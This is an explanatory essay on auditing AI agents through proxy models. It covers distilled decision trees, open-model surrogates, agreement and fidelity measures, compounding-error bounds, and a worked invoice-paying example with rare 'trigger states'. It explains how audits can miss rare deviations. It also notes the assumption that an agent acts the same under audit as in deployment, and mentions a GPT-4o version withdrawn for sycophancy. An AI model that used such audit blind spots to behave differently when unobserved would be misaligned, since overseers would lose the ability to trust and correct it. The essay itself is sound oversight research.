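# When a Proxy Model Can Stand In for an Agent Under Audit

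## Proxies, agents and what an audit must decide

In AI auditing, a proxy is a model that an auditor studies in place of the system under audit. That system, the agent, observes a situation, chooses an action, and then faces the situation that follows. A program that plays a video game is an agent, and so is a language model that reads supplier invoices and pays them. The proxy is simpler than the agent or easier to access. The auditor tests the proxy, or proves something about it, and applies the conclusion to the agent.

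Applying a finding about the proxy to the agent needs a justification, because the two can match in every case examined so far and still differ in one that causes harm. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the match (action-agreement rates, agreement under intervention, distances between distributions, bisimulation metrics, value equivalence), and a proxy can do well on one and badly on another. The appropriate measure depends on what the auditor has to decide.

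### Why auditors use proxies

Some agents are too large for formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof that a system never does some specified bad thing. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews attempts to verify agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. Even deciding whether any input within a given region makes a neural network choose an unsafe action is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time that exact methods need grows exponentially with the size of the network. The survey compares tools on small networks, for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, and low-probability failures over long runs remain open problems for these tools.

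Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. According to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, that model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol takes roughly 75. At 40 minutes each, 10,000 tasks run one after another would take about 278 days. Running them in parallel would take less time but wouldn't reduce the cost, and 10,000 trials is a modest number when testing for rare failures.

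Other agents are closed. An auditor with white-box access can inspect a model's weights and internal activity, while one with black-box access can see only its outputs. Methods that trace a model's behaviour to its internal parts need white-box access, but most outsiders reach the leading language models through an interface that returns text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families in its experiments because those models do not expose even the probabilities.

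Finally, the agent may have changed since somebody last tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company withdrew a newly deployed version of GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 because it was sycophantic. It also says that OpenAI continuously trains GPT-5's router, which picks a model for each question, on live use. In its later card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that it keeps revising its models, so recent snapshots may score a little differently from the figures in earlier cards. An auditor who relies on last month's test of the same product is therefore using a proxy.

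### Four kinds of proxy

Of the four, a decision tree distilled from a policy rests on the oldest idea. The tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on features of the situation, ending in an action, and distillation means training it to copy a larger model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for building such trees from a neural network. The network first plays the game, and a tree-fitting algorithm learns from a record of its choices. The tree then plays, reaching situations that the network might never have reached, and the method records the action the network would have taken in each. The algorithm fits a new tree to the expanded record, and the cycle repeats, with extra weight on situations where the worst action would reduce expected reward the most.

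For the video game Pong, 80 rounds of this produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score. The tree was also much faster to check. Bastani and colleagues computed how far each of five game positions could shift before the tree changed its action, and each computation took under three seconds. On a comparable neural network, a leading verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

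*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees can grow too deep for anyone to work through by hand. The original VIPER experiments revealed a more serious problem for an auditor. On a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in every trial, yet a verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot know whether it has others.

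The second kind of proxy simplifies the environment along with the agent. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train an encoder that sorts the continuous situations of a control task into a finite set of abstract ones (between 512 and 65,536 in their experiments). They also train a distilled policy that acts on the abstract situations. The resulting model is small enough for a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a finite model. The proved guarantees hold only for the distilled policy. Delgrange and colleagues connect it to the original policy by comparing the two policies' average scores, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

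An open language model can also stand in for a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues call the open model a surrogate. One of their pairs is Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They give both models the same true-or-false reading questions and compare how strongly each leans towards one answer. Then they delete one sentence of the prompt at a time and compare how far each deletion shifts that leaning in the two models. If the shifts matched, a researcher could study Llama's internals and hope to learn something about GPT-4o. However, nobody trained Llama to copy GPT-4o, as a distilled tree is trained to copy its target, so researchers have to test whether the two models resemble each other.

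The last kind of proxy is a model that has already passed an assessment and now stands in for its successor. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card, the company evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash under its Frontier Safety Framework, an in-house policy on severe risks, and found that it reached none of the capability thresholds. It then judged that version 3.8 had no meaningful new capabilities in those areas and relied on the earlier results. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* instead relies on results from a more capable model, Gemini 3 Pro, and treats them as an upper limit on Flash's capabilities. This second argument is safer for judging what a model can do, but less useful for judging carelessness, since a weaker model can easily make more mistakes.

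OpenAI did not repeat its GPT-5 safety tests for the "pro" setting, which spends more computation on each answer, because it regarded the existing results as "strong proxies". The *GPT-5.5* system card uses the same phrase, but OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk. Outsiders have objected to the practice, or at least to silence about it. A comment under the LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who said of an earlier Pro model that a developer should say so openly if it skips a full assessment because the results would hardly differ. European rules on similar models regulate this kind of reliance.

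### States, actions and values

All four kinds of proxy fit into one mathematical description. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent chooses an action in each state by following a rule, possibly random, called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state. The record of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. Each step also yields a reward, a number that measures how well that step went; a loss is a negative reward. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. The value function gives a policy's average return from a given starting state.

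A Markov decision process is the package of states, actions, rewards and rules of change, under the condition that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. In symbols it consists of

- a set S of states and a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1.

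Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and π̂(a | s) for the same probability under the proxy. A trajectory is τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …). Its return is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

and the value of policy π from state s is the expectation

V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s],

where π supplies the actions and P the states that follow.

An agent's actions help determine which states it meets, so one early difference between agent and proxy can lead them into different parts of the state space, where they differ more. An auditor who compares them must therefore say whether the comparison uses the states the agent meets or those the proxy meets. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, shows that these two choices give different scores for the same pair, and that a third choice, states selected because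 they are interesting, gives another score.

The other problem is that a language-model agent acts on its whole history of messages and tool results. If the auditor's definition of a state omits part of that history, the agent may act differently in what looks like the same state, and the proxy cannot account for the difference. Including the full history in the state restores the Markov condition, but it makes the state space so large that hardly any state occurs twice.

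### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a statement that agent and proxy differ by at most a given tolerance, on a given measure, with a given confidence and under stated assumptions. Few audits produce a statement this explicit. The guarantee that Delgrange and colleagues prove for their abstract models comes close, and it illustrates what each part of a certificate must specify. However, it relates the abstract model to the distilled policy running in the real environment and does not cover the original agent.

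| Part | What it settles | In the guarantee of Delgrange and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The quantity on which the two may differ | Average error in the abstract model's rewards and next states |
| Distribution | The mix of situations that the comparison covers | The states that the distilled policy visits in the long run |
| Tolerance | The largest difference that the certificate allows | The error found in the sample plus a margin ε |
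| Confidence | The probability that the sampling has not misled the auditor | At least 1 − δ |
| Access | What the auditor must be able to see or do | Run the distilled policy in the real environment and record states and rewards |
| Assumptions | What must hold beyond the data | Bounded rewards; long-run behaviour that does not depend on the starting state; an abstraction that keeps the labels of states, such as "failed" |

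The guarantee requires at least ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) steps of interaction to estimate the two errors within ε. With the experiments' settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is about 33,400 steps. Halving ε quadruples the number, while cutting δ tenfold adds only about a third. A margin of 0.01 is also a hundred times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 steps, so a valid certificate can be uninformative about such a failure.

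The auditor has to distinguish the audit distribution, the mix of situations on which agent and proxy were compared, from the deployment distribution, the mix that the agent meets in use. Taking more samples from the audit distribution does not close a gap between the two. Chlenski and colleagues propose a principle of least privilege, under which testing a proxy should require no more access to the target than the claim needs. Testing a claim about outputs, for example, should not require access to the weights. They also hold that such a test is valid only for a particular dataset and claim, so anyone who calls one model a good proxy for another has to say for what.

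Assumptions about the agent are the easiest for auditors to leave unwritten. Almost every comparison depends on the deployed agent being the one the auditor sampled, and on it behaving the same way under audit as in use. Auditors cannot establish either assumption by sampling more behaviour under audit.

### Three decisions and what they ask

Suppose first that the auditor must decide whether to release the agent, based on whether its expected loss in use, or its chance of a severe failure, stays under some limit. A proxy that looks better than the agent may let a harmful agent through, which is a worse error than delaying a harmless release because the proxy looks worse. The auditor therefore needs only a one-sided bound on how much worse the agent can be than the proxy. If the proxy's expected loss is L and the certificate guarantees that the agent's is at most ε higher, the agent passes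 when L + ε is below the limit. The proxy need not resemble the agent step by step, and it can be deliberately pessimistic, as long as some agents can still pass.

To choose between two agents, an audit must rank them correctly, but it doesn't need accurate values for either. If each agent has its own proxy, and each proxy's value lies within ε of its agent's, then the proxies rank the agents correctly whenever the proxies' values differ by more than 2ε. A bias that affects both proxies equally cancels out, so a proxy that is useless for checking an absolute limit may still work well for ranking. Conversely, an error tolerance that is small enough for a release decision can be too large to rank two closely matched agents.

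Searching for the cause of a failure is the most demanding of the three purposes, and the one where a proxy that looks good does the most harm. Bewley builds on an argument Zhou made in 2004 about rules extracted from neural networks. Where the original model errs, a simplified copy can reproduce the error or give the right answer, but not both. The right answer is better if the copy will replace the original, but someone who wants to keep using the original and understand it needs the copy to reproduce the error. A copy that outperforms the original is then a bad result because it hides the original's limits. For this purpose, the proxy has to fail in the same states as the agent and for the same reasons, and how well it does on average over ordinary states matters little.

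Bewley criticizes Bastani and colleagues for mixing the two aims, since they trained a tree on the states that the tree itself visits and then, on his reading, used it to prove properties of the network. This seems a little harsh, because their stated goal was a policy that a verifier could handle, and the proofs they report are about trees. A developer who deploys the tree instead of the network has no proxy problem, because the tree is then the agent. Bewley's objection applies fully to an auditor who verifies the tree while the network remains in use.

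### An agent that pays invoices

Consider an agent that handles 100 invoices a day. For each one, it reads the document, looks up the supplier and pays an account. Its proxy always pays the correct account. The agent does too, except in a trigger state, a rare state in which it departs from the proxy. Each invoice has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a trigger state, in which case the agent pays the wrong account, at a loss of 1 unit. A decision tree fitted to past payments would be such a proxy if the record happened to contain no trigger states.

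The example can be written as a Markov decision process with two types of state and two actions. Each invoice is either ordinary, with probability 0.9999, or a trigger, with probability 0.0001, and the agent pays either the right account or the wrong one. The reward is 0 for a right payment and −1 for a wrong one. The discount factor is γ = 0.99 per invoice, so a loss 100 invoices later, a full day's work, counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. The agent's choices do not affect which invoice comes next, so P(s′ | s, a) is the same for every s and a.

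At this rate, a trigger arrives on average about once every 100 days. In a real payment system, a supplier that changes its bank details may turn all its invoices into triggers at once, and a supplier left unpaid will send a reminder, which adds a new document to the queue. The example excludes both, so the agent and the proxy always receive the same invoices and differ only in how they handle a trigger.

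## How often the proxy and the agent choose the same action

The most direct way to compare a proxy with its agent is to show both of them the same states and count the matches. The action-agreement rate is the share of sampled states in which they choose the same action. If π(s) and π̂(s) are the single actions that agent and proxy take in state s, and d is the mix of states in the sample, the rate is

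A = P(π(s) = π̂(s)), with s drawn from d,

and the disagreement rate is ε = 1 − A. In the invoice example A is 99.99% and ε is 0.0001.

The measure comes from work in the 1990s on extracting readable rules from neural networks, where it was called fidelity. Bewley recounts that in 1995 Andrews and colleagues proposed judging extracted rules by fidelity, accuracy on the underlying task, consistency across training conditions, and comprehensibility. Around the same time, Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees to trained networks' answers. Those networks mostly classified fixed examples, so a wrong answer on one example did not affect the next.

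This measure is a reasonable first choice because it needs only outputs, so it works on a closed model. It doesn't require a reward function or a model of the environment. An auditor who has a log of the agent's states and actions only has to run the proxy. For the invoice agent, a month of ordinary work gives 3,000 comparisons without running the agent again. Anyone with the log and the proxy can repeat the count and look up each case where the two disagree.

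### What the percentage depends on

A proxy can match the agent's actions at a very high rate and still perform badly, because the rate depends on whose states the auditor samples. Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The test states came from the original policy's driving, so they would include few of the awkward positions that result from a tree's driving.

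Some agreement also comes free. If an agent approves 99% of invoices and a proxy approves all of them unread, the two agree 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where C is the agreement that would arise if the two chose independently, each with its usual frequencies. In the worked example, with "right account" and "wrong account" as the two actions, the proxy always takes the same action, so C equals A and kappa is exactly 0. But suppose the auditor records which account each one pays, and 500 suppliers send equal numbers of invoices. Then C is about 0.002 and kappa about 0.9999. Both values are correct. The proxy is very good at predicting which supplier the agent will pay and has no ability at all to predict which invoices the agent will misdirect.

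Agents that choose at random are also harder to compare with a proxy. Suppose that in some state the agent pays an invoice at once with probability 51% and holds it for review with probability 49%. A proxy with these probabilities reversed behaves almost identically, yet its most likely action is different. If the proxy instead pays at once 99% of the time, its most likely action matches the agent's, but it behaves quite differently. Comparing sampled actions doesn't help much either, since two exact copies of this agent would agree only about half the time. The auditor has to compare the probabilities themselves, which requires either an interface that reveals them or many samples from the same state.

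*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a market in which one hotel learns from a competitor's prices but cannot see how many rooms the competitor has left. Several prices can therefore be valid in the same visible situation, and the paper argues for imitating the distribution of prices instead of a single one.

### How small errors build up over a run

An auditor who runs the proxy to estimate the agent's losses needs the two to stay close for a whole run. Take a run of T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the disagreement rate on the agent's own states. Start agent and proxy in the same state and give them the same luck from the environment, so that they stay together until they first disagree. If ε is the same at every step, the chance that they have parted by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, the proxy then pays a cost of 1 at every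 step where the agent would have paid nothing. The expected extra cost over the run is at most

ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2.

It can approach εT² if the disagreements all come at the start. Ross and Bagnell published this bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε,

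where J is the expected total cost of a run. At 99.9% agreement over 100 steps, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, whereas 100 unconnected decisions would add at most 0.1.

Real losses can come close to the worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The example's formula for the number of mistakes fits a sequence where one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels it. If the model errs 0.1% of the time when the previous item is correct, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items.

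The damage is often much smaller because a policy can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which ε is now the learner's disagreement rate on the states that the learner visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The learner's extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if a single error ruins the rest of the run, and the bound is then quadratic again.

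The proof does not require the expert to be any good, so an auditor can exchange the roles and treat the agent as the learner and the proxy as the expert. This gives a bound on the agent's cost,

J(π) ≤ J(π̂) + uTε,

with ε measured on the agent's own states and u computed for a proxy that takes over after one of the agent's deviations. That is the direction a release decision needs. For a day of 100 invoices, the quadratic bound allows an extra loss of 1 unit. Since a wrong payment costs 1 unit and does not affect the next invoice, u is 1 and the second bound gives 0.01 units, which is the true figure.

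### Learning from the proxy's own mistakes

Proxy builders can reduce the drift by collecting data where the proxy goes wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) for this purpose. The learner runs, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. VIPER's cycle of playing, labelling and refitting adapts DAgger.

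One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A simple controller learned from a human driver how to steer based on the screen image. When the controller trained only on the human's laps, more laps brought no improvement, because they were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, the kart no longer fell off.

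In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A copy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right against one, a position that was not in its training data. DAgger added the positions where the copy got stuck to the training data, and the copy eventually learned to get out of them. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors.

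To use DAgger, someone must be able to put the agent into a state it did not reach itself and record its response, so a log is not enough. For a language-model agent, this means giving it a history of messages and tool results that the proxy produced. The agent may respond to such a history differently from one of its own.

A count of disagreements also treats trivial and disastrous ones alike. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. The best policy walks left and turns down just before the end, for a reward of T. One imitator always walks left, so it differs from the best policy at only one point, but it misses the turn and gets nothing. Another always walks right and disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, yet it earns T − α, where α is less than 1. The action-agreement rate is higher for the first imitator than for the second.

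VIPER's extra weight on costly states is meant to prevent this. The weight of state s is

w(s) = V^π(s) − min_a Q^π(s, a),

where Q^π(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy afterwards. In the original experiments on Pong, DAgger without weights needed 7,967 nodes for the perfect score that VIPER's 769-node tree achieved. For a score of 20 out of 21, it needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER 127. A later test disagrees. On the original Atari version of the game, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* found that trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without the weights. The tenfold saving may therefore depend on the implementation.

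The weighting has a more basic fault for an audit, because a tree fitted to the invoice agent this way would ignore exactly the states in which the agent fails. On an ordinary invoice, the agent pays correctly and the worst action would cost 1 unit, so the weight is 1. In a trigger state, the agent already takes the worst action, so V^π(s) equals the minimum and the weight is 0. This is not a defect when the goal is to build a good tree, but an auditor who uses the method should compute the weights from the proxy's values or from the harm itself.

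### When the length of the run stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning, which means copying from recorded runs alone, need not scale badly with run length, although many researchers had taken the quadratic bound to mean that it must. The result depends on several conditions. The training must use the logarithmic loss, log(1/π̂(a | s)), which heavily penalizes a proxy for giving a low probability to an action that the agent took. The proxy's policy class must contain a policy that matches the agent exactly. The total reward of a run must lie between 0 and a fixed R, whatever the run's length, and the policy should use the same parameters at every step, so that longer runs do not add parameters to learn.

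For an agent that does not choose at random, the shortfall in the proxy's expected reward is then at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| the number of candidate policies. T does not appear. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 runs bring the shortfall down to 1% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If the total reward can grow with T, the bound grows in proportion to T but not to its square. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs did not make the copies worse.

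Their proof replaces the per-step rate with the probability ρ that agent and proxy differ at least once in a run. The gap in expected reward is at most Rρ. Agent and proxy visit the same states until they first differ, so ρ is the same whichever one supplies the states, and an auditor who reports it doesn't have to choose between them. But ρ is a much stricter measure. If disagreements are independent, a pair that agrees on 99.9% of steps will agree on every step in about 90% of 100-step runs and 37% of 1,000-step runs. The invoice agent and its proxy agree on every step on about 99% of days.

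Ross and Bagnell's result still holds. If an auditor knows only the value of ε, the worst case is still T²ε, as Foster and colleagues say. They proved that a particular way of training avoids producing a proxy that reaches this worst case.

Auditors usually choose a proxy because it is simpler than the agent, so the condition most likely to fail in an audit is that the proxy's class contains the agent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, including when developers distil a strong model into a weaker one. They found that the trained copy can be worse than the best one in its class by a factor that grows with the length of the run, and proved that every method that adds up losses step by step has this limitation.

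Experiments support this. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues distilled policies that saw the full state of a walking simulator into policies that saw only partial observations. Across runs of 50 to 450 steps, the error of behaviour cloning depended strongly on run length, and DAgger's depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had found that error depended little on length in similar tasks where the copy could represent the original, so Song and colleagues suspect the main cause is that their copies could not represent the originals.

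Continuous actions such as steering angles or joint forces are harder still. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors in these actions can compound exponentially, and a lower bound by Simchowitz and colleagues shows that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

### What a clean test can support

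If the agent and proxy disagree at a true rate of ε, an auditor who compares them on n independent states has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of finding no disagreement. For the invoice agent, ε is 0.0001, so the chance that a check of 3,000 invoices finds nothing is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, even though the agent is sure to misdirect a payment eventually.

To get a 95% upper bound, the auditor looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

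p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 invoices the bound is about 0.1%, ten times the true rate. A single disagreement in the sample would raise it to about 0.16%.

| Invoices compared | Days of work | Chance of a clean result | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 97% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 5% | 0.01% |

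In the last row, a clean run of 30,000 would support a bound of 0.01%, but an agent whose true rate is 0.01% produces such a run only one time in twenty. To pass reliably, an agent needs a true rate well below the limit the auditor wants to confirm.

The calculation also assumes that the sampled states are independent, and states from the same run often aren't. If triggers arrive together, as they may when a supplier changes its bank details, 100 invoices may be little more informative than one. If the auditor treats each day as a single observation, a month with no disagreements provides 30 observations, and the auditor can conclude only that fewer than about 9.5% of days contain a disagreement. Foster and colleagues run into the same problem in learning, where longer runs contain more steps but need not reduce the error in proportion, because the steps depend on one another.

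The earlier formulas are needed to convert a bound on ε into a bound on expected loss. For the invoice agent, an upper bound of 0.1% on ε means an expected loss of at most 0.1 units a day. If one error could ruin a whole day, the expected loss could be as high as 10 units a day with the same clean test.

### Good matches that misled

*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows that policies can match on paper but be far from matching in use. The study uses a simulator in which a rule-based policy sets hotel room prices and several automatic editors try to make another policy behave like it. Here, the rule-based policy is the benchmark and corresponds to the agent, while each edited policy is a potential proxy.

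The editors worked from summaries of how the two policies' price distributions differed in 12 regions, defined by time, remaining rooms and market conditions. They had no access to the benchmark's price in any given state, and they could change only a table of target prices. One editor was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which made 2,500 proposals. Others searched for changes without a language model, and a simple baseline converted the summaries directly into a table.

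Zhu and Chang tested each result on 5,000 new booking episodes. They compared price histograms by adding the absolute differences between them, which gives 0 for identical histograms and 2 for histograms with no price in common. They did this for all episodes pooled, for each episode separately, and for the states the benchmark visits.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Distance, pooled | Distance, per episode | Distance on the benchmark's states |
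|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language-model editor | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Direct conversion | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Unedited starting policy | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Guided search, larger budget | 99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |

The two search methods' prices came closest to the benchmark's, both pooled and on the benchmark's own states, but both methods earned less than the policy they started from. They had roughly the right overall mix of prices but charged them at the wrong times. The language-model editor's revenue was statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark's, even though its prices on the benchmark's states were further from the benchmark's than the unedited policy's were.

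Zhu and Chang did not measure agreement state by state, but their histogram distances set a minimum on how often the policies disagreed. If two histograms over the same states are a distance D apart, the policies must choose different prices in at least a fraction D/2 of those states. The language-model editor therefore disagreed with the benchmark in at least about 60% of the benchmark's states, yet earned almost the same revenue. For tree search the minimum is only 16%, but the true figure could be far higher. These results come from one simulator, one benchmark and one main run of the language model. They show that a close histogram does not guarantee similar revenue, but they are too few to estimate how often revenue differs despite a close histogram.

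Revenue alone would not have been a safe test either. *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes pricing policies that produced plausible revenue without following the benchmark's pricing discipline. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers imitation learning, recommends checking low imitation error against complete runs of the task.

A proxy with high fidelity can still miss the part of a model that matters, even when there is no feedback between actions and states. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained neural networks to predict numbers and then fitted a linear model to each network's predictions. He measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the linear model reproduces. For comparison, he fitted another linear model directly to the data.

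On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the copy had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, below the network's 0.87 and also below the 0.78 of a linear model fitted without the network. The copy missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part included what made the network more accurate than the linear model. An auditor who used the copy to estimate the network's R² would have put it 0.20 too low.

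The copy can also have a smaller error than the network. For California house prices, Eshbaugh trained both on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them inside and outside it. In the middle range, fidelity was 0.651, and the typical error was 0.718 for the copy and 0.519 for the network. In the top tenth of incomes, fidelity was almost the same, at 0.675, but the error was 0.841 for the copy and had risen to 0.927 for the network. The 2026 poster version of *Faithful to What?* gives the full results.

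These are small experiments with linear copies, and a fidelity of 0.65 is not high. Still, the fidelity score did not show that the network had become much worse, or that the copy now looked better than the network. Overestimating a model in this way is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release it. A match on ordinary inputs also does not establish that two models rely on the same features. An auditor can test this only by changing the inputs and comparing the responses.

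## Whether the proxy gives the same answer for the same reasons

Suppose the invoice agent pays the account number on the invoice, while the proxy pays the account on file for that supplier. The two numbers match on 9,999 invoices in 10,000, so a month's log will probably show perfect agreement. An auditor who changes the account number on one invoice and gives it to both will see them pay different accounts.

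The edit is an intervention: the auditor changes one thing, keeps the rest fixed and observes the response. Agent and proxy agree under intervention if they respond alike to the same changes. Let f(x) be a numerical output of the agent on input x, such as how strongly it prefers paying at once to holding the invoice, and let c(x) be the changed input. The agent's response is

Δf(x, c) = f(x) − f(c(x)),

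and the auditor compares it with the proxy's response over many inputs and changes. The subtraction removes any constant difference, so a proxy that is always slightly more confident than the agent can still respond identically. An auditor with white-box access can also change an internal part, such as the activity of a group of artificial neurons, but must then say which part of the proxy corresponds to it.

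This kind of test covers only the changes someone tried. Editing the amount or the due date would not have distinguished the two payment rules.

DFKI, a German AI research centre, uses the term "internal fidelity" for how closely the reasons for a simplified model's predictions match those of the black box it is fitted to. One measure counts how many of their most influential inputs the two models share. Another compares counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would change each model's answer.

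### Four levels of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues apply the idea in their true-or-false test, where they measure a model's leaning by its log-odds,

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x),

which is positive when the model favours "true". A language model turns raw scores for all the words it knows into probabilities by dividing by a common total. That total cancels in the subtraction, so an outsider who sees only two log-probabilities gets the same number as someone who can read the raw scores.

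The log-odds also have a simple geometric meaning. If z is the model's final internal state, written as a list of numbers, then ℓ = z · v, where v is a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false". Deleting a sentence moves the state by Δz and changes the log-odds by

Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v).

Chlenski and colleagues call this change the sentence's attribution. It depends on how far the state moves and whether it moves along the direction that matters for the answer.

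They then define four levels of fidelity. In the formulas, S is the proxy, T is the target model, r² is the squared correlation between two lists of numbers, and α is the attention weights, which record how much a model draws on each part of the prompt.

| Level | Measure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | F_pred = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T) | Log-probabilities from both models |
| Attribution | F_attr = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T) | The same, with and without each sentence |
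| Mechanistic | r² between the two models' values of ‖Δz‖, of cos(Δz, v), or of α | Internals of both models |
| Cross-level | F_cross = r²(α_S, Δℓ_T) | Internals of the proxy, log-probabilities from the target |

The eleven models were four from Meta's Llama family, four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All of them are now well behind the frontier. The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions about short passages. Deleting one sentence at a time from each prompt, including sentences in the instructions, gave 27,516 changed prompts.

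Across the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, and every pair had a lower r² for attributions than for predictions. Even between the closely related Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, r² fell from 0.956 for predictions to 0.826 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median r² for attributions was only 0.168.

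Random variation in the models' outputs explains almost none of the disagreement between them. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and estimated that noise alone would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for any pair. The remaining agreement is also real, since median attribution fidelity for the passage's sentences alone fell from 0.404 to 0.017 when they shuffled one model's attributions among comparable sentences.

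### What happens when the answer is held fixed

The two numbers are not on a common scale, so they don't show that models agree far more on answers than on reasons. Most models' log-odds on BoolQ form two clusters, one for questions whose answer is "true" and one for "false". Two models that sort the questions into the same clusters will get a high r² even if they agree on nothing else. If the clusters are equally large, their centres are six within-cluster standard deviations apart, and the models' log-odds are unrelated within each cluster, the correlation over all questions is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and r² is 0.81.

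The clusters raise agreement on attributions much less, because a constant offset between "true" and "false" questions cancels when one log-odds value is subtracted from another. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recomputed both measures on subsets of the questions.

| Questions | Median F_pred | Median F_attr | Pairs with higher F_pred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
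| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Most of the gap disappears when the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses among questions that both models got right. When both models are correct, they differ considerably in confidence but agree moderately well on which sentences matter.

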